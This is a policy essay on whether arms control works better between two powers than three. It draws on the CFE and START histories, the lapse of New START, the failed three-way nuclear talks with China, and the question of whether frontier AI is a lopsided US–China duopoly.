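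The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)* gives combined totals for the two alliances. Each alliance could have half, which was 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. No country could have more than about a third of the combined total. For tanks this limit was about 13,300, so the Soviet Union could hold two-thirds of its alliance's share.

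Britain and France had refused to let Moscow count their missiles with American ones in the INF talks. They could accept grouping by alliance more easily in the CFE talks, because every member of both alliances took part and helped divide its side's allowance.

Two equal sides did not guarantee an agreement. NATO and the Warsaw Pact began negotiating force reductions in the 1970s, but the talks repeatedly stopped and started, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The CFE negotiations between the same alliances took only 20 months, according to FAS. Gorbachev's willingness to accept large cuts as the Soviet position in Eastern Europe collapsed made the difference. The encyclopedia article *CFE Treaty* notes that the treaty required steep Soviet reductions but barely affected NATO, which would have been inconceivable earlier in the Cold War.

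The treaty worked very well for a while. The Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty* reports that its members removed more than 52,000 weapons between 1992 and 2008, nearly 18,000 more than the limits required, and carried out some 6,000 inspections.

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe was weakened when one of the two blocs it limited disappeared. The Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991 and the Soviet Union that December. The successor states split the Soviet allowance in the Tashkent Agreement of May 1992, according to NTI, an American nonprofit. By 2004 every Warsaw Pact signatory outside the former Soviet Union had joined NATO, with the Czech Republic and Slovakia in place of Czechoslovakia.

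The balance had shifted far toward NATO by 2007. In 1990 the treaty had allowed NATO 78,800 weapons across the five categories. By January 2007 the separate limits of the countries then in NATO added up to 101,697, and Russia's limit was 28,216. NATO members actually held 61,281 weapons, far fewer than their limits allowed but still more than two and a half times Russia's 23,266.

In 1999 the members of the CFE Treaty signed an adapted version that replaced the limits on each bloc with limits on each country. NATO governments would not ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended its participation in the original treaty in 2007 and left in 2023, and NATO members then suspended their own participation. Simonet (2025), in *The CFE Treaty Is Dead*, asks whether the treaty's methods could still help a ceasefire in Ukraine.

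Grouping countries into two sides works well when they already form two stable camps, but it doesn't help with three rivals who distrust one another. The CFE Treaty is weaker evidence against the two-party claim than its 22 signatures suggest, because the negotiators made agreement possible by recreating a two-sided balance.

### Removing three nuclear states

Washington and Moscow signed START I in July 1991. Within five months the Soviet Union had dissolved, leaving long-range nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, so arms control under the treaty now involved five countries instead of two. The Arms Control Association's *The Lisbon Protocol At a Glance* puts the strategic warheads outside Russia at about 1,900 in Ukraine, 1,410 in Kazakhstan and 100 in Belarus. Ukraine alone had more on its soil than Britain, France and China had combined, though Moscow kept control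 of the launch codes.

On 23 May 1992 the United States and four Soviet successor states, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, signed the Lisbon Protocol. To avoid rewriting START I, the negotiators redefined "Union of Soviet Socialist Republics" to mean all four successors, according to the State Department's text of the *Lisbon Protocol*. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also promised to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons "in the shortest possible time", according to the text published by the Federation of American Scientists. The protocol thus made these three states parties to START I while committing them to give up nuclear weapons.

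All five governments had to ratify START I before it could take effect, so even Belarus could block it. FAS (1995) dates American approval to October 1992 and Belarusian approval to February 1993, but the treaty did not enter into force until 5 December 1994, more than three years after it was signed. The INF Treaty had taken six months. Ukraine accounted for much of the delay. Its parliament wanted compensation and security guarantees, and Russia would not complete its own ratification until the other three former Soviet republics had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

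Ukraine eventually agreed to give up the warheads in return for reactor fuel, aid and promises from Russia, Britain and the United States to respect its borders. By the end of 1996 all the warheads had gone to Russia, and Washington and Moscow could again negotiate by themselves.

The delay and the effort both governments put into getting back to two support the modest claim that fewer parties make agreement easier. But the method depended on unusual circumstances. The three countries had inherited weapons they could not readily use, they needed foreign money and recognition, and both major powers wanted them disarmed. An established nuclear power has no comparable reason to give up its weapons. Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 and its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 have also made promises about borders a much weaker incentive to do so.

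### What do the statistics show?

Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 arms agreements between two or more parties since 1713. That is enough to look for patterns, but few studies have directly tested whether the number of parties matters.

Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *Signed but Not Sealed*, using a database of 128 agreements at Uppsala University. They measured the ratification gap, the share of signatories that had not ratified. The gap had no statistically significant relationship with whether an agreement was bilateral or multilateral, or with how intrusive its verification was. They suspect domestic politics matters more.

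This result is weak evidence that the number of parties makes no difference. The researchers did the work during a two-day event, and their data omit negotiations that never produced a text. The measure also suits large treaties better than small ones, since a two-party agreement can only have a gap of 0, 50 or 100 percent. START I had five parties after Lisbon, and a gap of even one country would have meant no treaty.

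*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) uses the same database to study verification. It finds 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s, and attributes the change to political timing. The number of parties can't easily explain so sharp a fall, because two-party talks were still possible, and the United States and Russia signed SORT in 2002 without including verification.

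Lippert compared 22 European agreements on conventional arms since the First World War to find which combinations of conditions were associated with success or failure. Limits on what each country could own tended to fail when great-power rivals were involved, which fits the eventual failure of the Washington and CFE treaties. He did not test whether the number of rivals mattered. In later work, Lippert found that success was strongly associated with having third-party states help carry out an agreement. Extra countries may therefore help when they act as monitors or guarantors, even if extra rivals make bargaining harder.

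Two student theses bear on this question but do not settle it. Budlong (2021), in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control*, examined how long 29 agreements lasted, but recorded only whether any member had nuclear weapons, so a two-party treaty and a worldwide one could be classified the same way. Moheb (2021), in *21st Century Trust Issues*, compared the number of parties with the number of verification methods in agreements from 1925 to 2010. The overall results were contradictory, but multilateral agreements with more members tended to use more methods.

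Other research points to obstacles that exist with any number of parties. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that the main obstacle is monitoring, which must reveal enough to prove compliance without exposing a country to attack. Vaynman's book adds that political upheaval can make rivals more willing to try an agreement because they become less certain the other side will cheat. Gorbachev's rise fits this explanation.

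A deeper problem is that governments choose the number of parties to suit the task. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, recommend multilateral treaties when a threat could come from anywhere and compliance places little burden on most members. They recommend two-party talks when the main worry is one rival's forces. If governments follow this logic, large treaties will often require less of each member, which could hide any harm done by adding parties. Egel and Vaynman expect compromise to become harder as the number grows, and are sceptical of three-way talks among the United States, Russia and China because a deal that suits two of them may be unacceptable to the third.

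## Why have nuclear talks that include China produced no limits?

Three successive American administrations have tried to bring China into nuclear arms talks. By early December 2026, their efforts had led to one formal US–China meeting and one three-way summit, but no limit on any weapon. In the same years, the last two nuclear treaties limiting American and Russian missiles ended. The number of parties might explain why the three powers could not agree, but replacing those treaties required agreement only between Washington and Moscow.

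### The end of the INF Treaty

The United States accused Russia of testing and then deploying a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty banned. Moscow denied this and complained that American missile-defence launchers in Eastern Europe could also fire cruise missiles. Washington gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended that August. In *Statement by U.S. Under Secretary of State for Arms Control*, DiNanno (2026) told the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, that President Donald Trump had left the treaty because Russian violations put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage".

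When Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, he cited China as well as Russia. The American commander in the Pacific had told Congress in 2017 that more than 90 percent of China's land-based missiles would violate the treaty if China belonged to it. Russia had also complained that its neighbours could build missiles it had given up. In 2007 the United States and Russia invited other countries to join the ban, but none did. China would have had to destroy most of its land-based missiles, while the United States, which relied on ships and aircraft in the Pacific, would have given up nothing new.

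George Perkovich, an American scholar of nuclear policy, suggests that cheating can be a sign that the military balance has turned against one party since it signed. In *No Losers*, he thinks Russia may have believed this had happened under the INF Treaty. If so, missiles outside the treaty helped to undermine it on both sides, though it is hard to know how much they mattered to Moscow.

By February 2026, according to DiNanno, the United States was close to deploying missiles with ranges that the INF Treaty had banned. China strongly objects to such missiles in Asia. The end of the treaty therefore gave the United States something it could offer to trade in talks with China, while adding to China's grievances.

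### Empty chairs and a single meeting

In 2019 Trump proposed arms control among the United States, Russia and China. In June 2020 his envoy, Marshall Billingslea, met Russian officials in Vienna and put Chinese flags in front of empty seats. The next month a Chinese official, Fu Cong, said China would gladly join if the United States cut its nuclear arsenal to China's level, but that he knew this would not happen.

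That October, the United States and Russia came close to a different deal. Russia offered to freeze its total number of warheads for a year if the two countries extended New START, which was due to expire in February 2021. Russia would not accept the verification that the United States wanted for the freeze, and Trump lost the election before they resolved the dispute. President Joe Biden took office on 20 January 2021 and dropped the demand for a wider deal. Two weeks later, the two governments extended New START for five years, the longest extension the treaty allowed.

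In November 2023 Chinese and American officials met in Washington to discuss nuclear arms control. China did not follow up, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan, and in July 2024 it announced that it had suspended the talks. Quieter contacts have continued, but the two governments have not negotiated about numbers of weapons. According to Arms Control Today's *Trump, Xi, Putin Failing to Tackle the Nuclear Threat* (2026), the State Department has described mid-level talks on Chinese force levels and testing, held alongside meetings of the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises.

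### How New START ran out

New START allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Washington broke off a separate dialogue on strategic stability. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's part in the treaty but promised to stay within its limits. He argued that the United States could not expect to inspect Russian bases while it helped Ukraine to defeat Russia.

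On 22 September 2025, Putin offered to keep New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that Trump called this a "good idea" but never formally answered. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

The two governments may have continued to observe the limits for a time. American and Russian envoys reportedly discussed six months of informal restraint at a meeting in Abu Dhabi. Putin's spokesman confirmed the discussions, though American officials did not. The Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament on 11 February that Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did. But the American arms control specialists Lewis and Stein (2026) point out in their podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* that an informal agreement has no inspections and no agreed definitions. A submarine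 could leave port with extra warheads and the other side would not know. By August, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Washington was refusing even to hold a dialogue.

DiNanno gave Washington's reasons the day after New START expired. The treaty did not cover Russia's thousands of shorter-range nuclear weapons, so it limited almost all deployed American weapons but only some of Russia's. It also did not cover Russia's new nuclear-powered cruise missile and torpedo, and it placed no limit on China, which he expected to have over 1,000 warheads by 2030. He concluded that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026".

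These are serious objections to a long-term treaty, but they are weaker reasons to refuse a one-year pause that either side could end at will. Two of the three concern only Russia, and a new two-party treaty could have dealt with them. Trump seemed unsure that he needed China, telling the New York Times in January, "I would do a deal with Russia without the Chinese." A month later his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called arms control without China impossible (Kimball 2026, *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*).

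### What the three leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump kept pressing for three-way talks. The White House said he raised them with President Xi Jinping on 24 September 2026, but the Chinese account of the meeting did not mention them. In October, Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, still said China was not ready for such talks, according to RT's *Песков* (2026).

On 19 November Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen for about 80 minutes, the first time the leaders of the three countries had met as a group. Only the last of the four points in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) concerns nuclear weapons. In it the leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and should not be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. They set no date, limit or agenda.

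The same three countries, along with Britain and France, had endorsed the same principle in January 2022 and said they wanted to make progress on disarmament. The five have held talks on nuclear matters since about 2010. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, makes both points in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Today, 2026) and calls the Shenzhen promise useful but "woefully insufficient".

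Xi called for the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons, according to Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026). Perhaps more interestingly, he did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before China will negotiate, as Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes.

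Xi may have been signalling flexibility or simply being a tactful host. Two statements support the second reading. A month earlier, China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, had called on the state with the largest arsenal to make "drastic and substantive reductions", according to Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026). On the morning of the summit, Trump told Fox News that when he asked China to stop building, the Chinese asked whether he would give up 2,000 American weapons, a figure nobody else has confirmed.

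The next day, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said that the summit might bring a detailed discussion closer, but that there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with Washington alone or among all three countries, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026). He also thought it rash to treat security as only a matter of nuclear weapons when countries were developing new kinds of arms. In the December issue of Arms Control Today, Kimball wrote that the United States was still not negotiating with Russia or China.

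### Why three powers can't all have parity

AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts the American and Russian stockpiles at more than 5,000 warheads each and China's at more than 600. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) estimates China's at 620. The examples below use 5,000 each for the United States and Russia and 620 for China. The American and Russian totals include retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, so they are much higher than the 1,550 that each country could deploy under New START.

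Suppose the United States insists on having at least as many warheads as Russia and China together, and Russia insists on having at least as many as the United States and China together. If A, R and C are the American, Russian and Chinese totals, then:

A ≥ R + C, and R ≥ A + C.

Substituting the second condition into the first gives A ≥ A + 2C, which is true only if C is zero. So both demands can be met only if China has no nuclear weapons.

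Russia is on good terms with China and is unlikely to make this demand. It has a more plausible one of its own, which is to match the United States, Britain and France together. Britain and France have about 500 warheads between them. If E stands for those warheads, Russia's condition becomes R ≥ A + E, and the two conditions together require C + E to be zero. China, Britain and France would all have to disarm. If they did not, and Washington and Moscow each built up to satisfy its own rule, neither could ever stop:

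| Step | American warheads | Russian warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Washington matches Russia and China | 5,620 | 5,000 |
| Moscow matches the United States, Britain and France | 5,620 | 6,120 |
| Washington responds | 6,740 | 6,120 |
| Moscow responds | 6,740 | 7,240 |

Each further round would add another 1,120 warheads to both stockpiles.

Washington has not adopted this rule. In June 2023 Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States did not need to outnumber its competitors combined to deter them. Waltz would have agreed, since a country that can retaliate after any attack does not need to match anyone's arsenal.

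A milder version of the problem still arises because American planners target other countries' nuclear forces as well as threatening retaliation. China has built roughly 300 new missile silos in three fields. If the planners assigned two warheads to each silo, they would use 600 of the 1,550 allowed under New START, leaving 950 for Russia and all other targets. The limit, which seemed comfortable in 2010, could then look too low even though Russia had added nothing. How serious this is depends on whether deterrence requires the ability to destroy silos, which American strategists have disputed since the 1960s.

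### Equal ceilings

The three powers could drop the idea of matching combinations and accept the same ceiling for each. The difficulty is where to set it.

| Ceiling for each country | Cut by the United States and Russia | Room for China to grow |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | None | 4,380 |
| 3,000 | 40% | 2,380 |
| 1,000 | 80% | 380 |
| 620 | 88% | None |

If all three countries accepted the same ceiling, a high one would permit a Chinese build-up about seven times the size of China's present stockpile, and a low one would require the United States and Russia to destroy most of their weapons. Even with equal ceilings, any two of the three would together have twice as many weapons as the third, which would worry the United States more than China as long as China and Russia are friendly.

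The cut of 2,000 that Trump described falls between these extremes. It would leave the United States with 3,000 warheads, nearly five times as many as China. But Russia would have 5,000, so Washington could hardly agree to it unless Moscow made a similar cut. Moscow might then ask what Britain and France would do, which is the kind of difficulty that the count of pairs predicts.

The naval powers of 1922 dealt with a similar problem by agreeing to an unequal ratio based on their existing fleets. A ratio based on present nuclear stockpiles would give China about 12 percent of the American total, whereas Japan accepted 60 percent. China is also expanding its stockpile quickly, so it has good reason to expect better terms later.

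### A freeze

Kimball proposes that the five recognised nuclear powers freeze the size of their forces, especially long-range missiles and bombers, and add no warheads to them. He thinks this would improve conditions for later cuts. No country would have to destroy weapons, and the five would not need to agree on a ratio between their forces.

For China, however, a freeze in 2026 would resemble the one that the Soviet Union rejected in 1964, when it had about one ICBM for every four American ones. China now has one warhead for every eight American ones. A freeze would stop China halfway through its build-up, while the United States and Russia would give up only additions they might not need. China might accept a freeze that also limited American missile defences, but such a freeze would no longer be simple.

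A freeze on warheads would also be hard to verify. Russia and the United States tried to agree on one in October 2020 but failed over verification, despite decades of experience inspecting each other. A freeze on new silos and submarines would be easier to check because they are visible to satellites.

### Counting launchers only

The three countries' forces are much closer in size when counted by launchers than by warheads, so in that respect limits on launchers would suit them better. In early 2023 US Strategic Command told Congress that China had more launchers for land-based ICBMs than the United States did, although many of the Chinese silos may have been empty. An equal ceiling on these launchers would not require any of the three to make an enormous cut. China could also accept such a limit without revealing how many warheads it has.

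A cap on launchers would have the same drawbacks as SALT I. The United States and Russia both have plenty of warheads in storage and could put more on their existing missiles. DiNanno mentioned the American reserve as something the president could use. Some Chinese launchers are mobile and harder to count than silos. Perkovich adds that a growing number of missiles can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, so a cap on launchers would also restrict China's conventional forces near Taiwan. Beijing would probably resist that more than a limit on ICBMs.

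### Two parallel deals

The last option is for Washington to make separate agreements with Moscow and Beijing. That leaves two pairs of countries to negotiate instead of three. The third pair, Russia and China, have no active nuclear dispute and already notify each other of missile launches.

Separate US agreements with Russia and China would both limit the same American arsenal. If Russia broke its agreement and the United States built more weapons in response, the United States might violate its agreement with China. Each agreement would therefore need an exception allowing the United States to respond to a breach of the other, and the more these exceptions weakened the limits, the less Russia or China would gain from them.

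The two agreements would be more compatible if they covered different things. Washington and Moscow could limit warheads, which they know how to do. Perkovich suggests that the United States offer to discuss with China limits on US interceptors in return for limits on missiles with ranges above 500 kilometres. He thinks such a trade could also suit Russia one day. It resembles the US–Soviet bargain of 1972, but it would be very hard to get approved by an American administration that has made a national missile shield one of its main projects.

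### China's small force and its secrecy

The size of China's arsenal helps explain why Beijing stays out. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), from the State Council Information Office, gives the official position that the countries with the largest arsenals should first make deep cuts that are verifiable, irreversible and legally binding. All the nuclear powers should then join multilateral negotiations "when conditions are ripe". Beijing gives no number that would make conditions ripe, so it can decide for itself when they are.

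China also points out that it has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and wants the other four recognised nuclear powers to promise the same. The United States has never accepted this, partly because its allies rely on the possibility that it might use nuclear weapons first to defend them. Nobody can verify such a promise, because a missile kept for retaliation looks the same as one meant for a first strike.

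The two governments disagree just as much about openness. DiNanno complained that China's arsenal has "no limits, no transparency, no declarations, and no controls". Beijing replies that openness about intentions matters most and that each country should decide for itself what else to reveal. This position suits a government that wants to hide a build-up, and Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) notes that the white paper gives only a limited explanation of why China is expanding its forces. Secrecy also has a military purpose. If an enemy learned where 300 warheads were, that would endanger about half of China's arsenal but only 6 percent of the American one. Coe and Vaynman's argument about monitoring therefore applies especially to China.

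Even advance notice of missile tests, a modest form of openness, has caused arguments. In July 2026 China test-fired a missile from a submarine. The United States and several other countries complained in Geneva about recent missile tests in the Pacific without the usual advance notice. Xinhua's *China urges relevant countries to stop abusing multilateral arms control mechanisms* (2026) reports that a Chinese spokesman accused them of hypocrisy. China gave notice of an ICBM test in 2024 and cites this as proof of good faith. A US–Chinese agreement to notify each other of launches would require very little of either country, so it would be a fair early test of the dialogue promised in Shenzhen.

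The parity explanation for Moscow's refusals in the 1960s fits China fairly well, and it suggests that any limits are a long way off. If China has 1,000 warheads in 2030, it will still have only a fifth as many as the United States has now. But China may never want full parity, and it might consider its position safe enough to negotiate much earlier.

### Missile defence

Missile defences threaten a small nuclear force more than a large one. The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to stop long-range missiles, and says they are there because of North Korea. On the cautious assumptions of the earlier example, China would still want two more warheads for each interceptor, or 88 more in all. If Golden Dome, Trump's planned national missile shield, had 1,000 interceptors, China would want 2,000 more warheads, which is over three times its present total.

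Chinese and Russian leaders both object to the US missile shield, and they condemned it together in May 2026, a week after Xi received Trump in Beijing (Lee and Wang, 2026, *Xi and Putin unite to criticise US*). The ABM Treaty's limit on missile defenses made the first cap on missiles possible, but the United States left the treaty in 2002 to defend itself against countries such as Iran and North Korea. American officials reply that a country should be free to defend its people, and that the threat from smaller nuclear powers is real.

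Missile defence is a better explanation for China's build-up than for its absence from talks. A government that feared American interceptors would have a strong reason to negotiate about them. But Washington has shown no wish to negotiate over Golden Dome, and has mainly invited China to discuss Chinese warheads. Perkovich thinks that recent American administrations have often proposed terms they knew China would refuse, because the proposals helped them win domestic funding for new weapons. He does not believe that China or Russia has been any keener on arms control.

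### Taiwan, Ukraine and Europe's two nuclear powers

Disputes over territory have mostly affected when the governments would talk. China cited arms sales to Taiwan when it dropped the 2023 talks, and in early 2026 it warned that another large sale could put Trump's visit at risk. But it had refused three-way talks in 2019 and 2020 for different reasons, and it agreed to meet in 2023 even though the United States was already arming Taiwan. China seems to withhold arms talks partly to gain leverage. Taiwan would still matter in any negotiation about missiles, because many of those missiles would be used in a war over the island.

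The war in Ukraine explains much of the breakdown between Washington and Moscow. The United States ended the dialogue because of the invasion, and Russia later suspended its participation in New START because of American help to Ukraine. Despite the war, Putin offered to keep New START's limits, and Trump met him in August 2025. They had planned to discuss arms control but ended the meeting before they got to it.

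Russia has also revived its old demand about British and French weapons. In October 2026 Peskov said that Russia and the United States could not ignore those arsenals in strategic stability talks, according to RIA Novosti's *Песков ответил на вопрос о диалоге России и США по стратстабильности* (2026). Washington would find this argument hard to dismiss, because if China's 620 warheads make a two-party treaty inadequate for the United States, the roughly 500 held by its British and French allies could make it inadequate for Russia. If both governments got their way, the talks would involve five countries and ten pairs of countries, instead of a single pair.

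But Moscow has not made the inclusion of Britain and France an absolute condition. It signed New START without them, and its September 2025 offer did not include them either. As in the 1980s, Moscow seems to use the demand more as leverage than as a reason to refuse an agreement.

### A two-party treaty lapsed too

The United States and Russia own nearly nine-tenths of the world's nuclear warheads, compared with the 99 percent that the United States and the Soviet Union owned in 1970. By this measure, the nuclear world is still closer to having two powers than three. But having two dominant arsenals does not appear to be enough for arms control, since Washington and Moscow have not replaced New START or even accepted a one-year pause that required only one president's agreement.

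A supporter of the two-party claim can answer that China was the reason. In 1970 China had about one warhead for every 500 the superpowers held between them, and they could sign SALT I without its consent. It now has one for every 16, and its arsenal is growing quickly. On this view, a third power can spoil a two-party treaty without attending the talks, once either party believes it must prepare to fight both the other and the third power.

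The events of early 2021 are a reason not to make too much of this. The three arsenals barely changed between October 2020 and February 2021, and China stayed outside the talks throughout. Trump's administration had held back from a simple extension of New START, and Biden's agreed to one within two weeks of taking office. The change of president made the difference. American officials learned more about China's new silos later that year, so Biden might have found the decision harder in 2022. But by then Russia had invaded Ukraine, and the inspections that made the treaty valuable had already stopped for reasons unrelated to China.

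China's growth therefore made a two-party treaty less attractive to Washington, and because of the hostility between Washington and Moscow, few people defended the treaty when it came up for replacement. It is hard to say which would have been enough by itself. The Senate would have been an obstacle to a new treaty either way because, as Perkovich argues, American politicians now suffer serious political damage if they compromise with any of these rivals.

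## Is frontier AI a contest between two powers?

American and Chinese companies build nearly all frontier AI models, meaning the most capable models at a given time. Segal's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), *The AI Balance of Power*, calls the AI world "currently bipolar". Eurasia Group sets two conditions for bipolarity, which are that the two powers are roughly equal and that both are far ahead of everyone else. Whether the United States and China meet these conditions depends a great deal on what one measures.

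### Computing power

Compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, is the closest thing AI has to a warhead count. *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of findings from the research institute Epoch AI, reports that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 was in the United States by October 2026, and about 10 percent was in China. China therefore had about 14 percent of the American total, while Lind's median great power had 27 percent of the leading state's GDP.

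The American lead was still growing. The United States took 78 percent of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to a report on a Taiwanese news site (何 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips, but they are weaker on average.

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would make about 1.5 million of them that year, while its American rival Nvidia would make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips would together have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip first shipped in 2022, and Nvidia's would have that of 23 million. Huawei would therefore produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, because it would make about a quarter as many chips, each with about a seventh of the computing power on average.

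Chinese companies have more compute than this suggests because they also use Nvidia chips, some of them smuggled. Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate would be about a third of China's compute, which implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents in total. Stanford University's AI institute puts the world total at 17.1 million (Stanford HAI 2026), so China would have had about 12 percent, close to Epoch's figure. Without smuggling, it would have had about 8 percent.

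Other countries have the remaining 18 percent of the compute added since 2022 but train few leading models with it. In Epoch's database of notable models, as charted by Poleg in August 2026, the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute.

### Models, researchers and money

The gap between the best American and Chinese models is smaller than the gap in compute. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American, as measured by an index that combines many tests. In its data, which run to at least December 2025, Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, and by seven on average. In November 2026 Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put the American lead at six to nine months.

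Other reports give the gap as a percentage. In April, Caixin Global (2026), summarising Stanford's AI Index, reported a 2.7 percent gap between the best American and Chinese models. In October, the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent. These figures may be consistent with Epoch's. If the best scores rise by 0.4 percent a month, a 3 percent gap equals seven and a half months of progress.

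It is harder to tell which way the gap is moving. In September 2026, *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) described China as catching up and quoted the China specialist Samm Sacks, who called the gap "narrow and fragile". Two months later, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that the gap could reach nine months because of American export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which is training a model on the answers of a stronger one.

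China also produces many models for the compute it has. Segal counts 40 notable American models in 2024, 15 Chinese and three European. Stanford's 2026 report counts 50 American models and 30 Chinese, so China made 60 percent as many with about a seventh of the compute. But these models depended heavily on foreign hardware. *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, by WireScreen, which sells supply-chain data, counts 22 notable models developed exclusively in China by 2025, only two of them trained on Chinese chips.

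The two countries are closest in talent. China trains nearly half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, according to Segal, though many go to the United States, where Wang says they find higher salaries and more compute. The Soviet Union seldom let its weapons scientists leave, so Washington could not recruit them this way.

The United States is far ahead of China financially. Stanford's 2026 report put private investment in American AI at $285.9 billion, up from about $109 billion in 2024. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms earned about a tenth as much from AI as the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Private investment figures exclude Chinese state funding, so they may exaggerate the gap in total spending.

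Frontier AI is probably best described as a lopsided duopoly. The United States and China hold nearly all the capacity to build it, and the United States has most of that capacity. Judged only by chips and money, AI could reasonably be called unipolar, but the US lead over China is short, at seven months, and no third country has models close to China's.

### Why a lead of a few months matters

The size of the lead determines how long the United States could pause before China caught up. Suppose American companies stopped improving their models for six months while Chinese companies kept up their pace. A seven-month lead would shrink to one month, but a four-month lead would become a two-month deficit. The loss would be smaller if the Chinese companies were partly copying American models, because the pause would leave them nothing new to copy.

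A seven-month lag also matters more when progress is faster. If AI research sped up fourfold, the leader would make as much progress in seven months as it used to make in 28. The debate over recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, is therefore very important here. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December 2026, describes full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human help, as not yet possible but perhaps near.

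According to Rhodium, Anthropic and many supporters of strict export controls believe the leader in frontier AI could gain a decisive advantage. They argue that the United States can safely slow development only if China slows down too. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and others expect progress to be more ordinary and think tighter controls would push China to make its own chips. If they are right, the size of the lead matters much less.

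Waltz's distinction between relative and absolute weapons may also apply to AI. A model that helps attackers break into computers may be valuable only while it is better than the defenders' model, in which case even a few months' lead could be dangerous. For other military uses, a model may be good enough regardless of what the rival has. A large gap could also delay an agreement if parity matters as much for AI as it did for SALT.

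### Chokepoints and middle powers

Neither country makes the leading AI chips by itself. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures almost all of them, according to Stanford HAI. Most of the high-bandwidth memory they need comes from South Korea. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and Japanese companies supply many of the chemicals and tools.

Even Huawei's best chip of 2025 contained processors made by TSMC and memory made by one of two South Korean companies, Samsung or SK Hynix. Epoch estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese memory, its output could stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

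None of these suppliers' countries trains models that match the best American or Chinese ones, so the suppliers are not poles, and their power is closer to a veto. The superpowers imported uranium early in the Cold War, but neither depended on a single foreign company to make nearly all its missiles. A war over Taiwan could cut off chips to both the United States and China, though Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China was 2.7 times as exposed to such a shock.

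China, in turn, controls some chipmaking materials. Ruberry (2026) reported in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* that China has about 90 percent of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors. China also provides more than 5 percent of the equipment and materials supplied to American chipmakers. Any American attempt to cut China off from chips therefore risks retaliation.

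Segal lists the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea as middle AI powers. They hope to lead in some part of the industry, such as chips or energy, and to benefit from using AI throughout their economies. But they would fall further behind if frontier models kept getting more expensive. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gives Europe about 5 percent of the world's compute in 2031, China 15 percent and the rest of the world outside the United States 11 percent. That would leave about 69 percent for the United States, so the forecast does not show a third power emerging.

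### American and Chinese export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Until recently, Chinese companies could generally rent the same chips in other countries (Epoch AI, April 2026). The Commerce Department bureau that administers the controls issued a rule in November to close this loophole (BIS, 2026).

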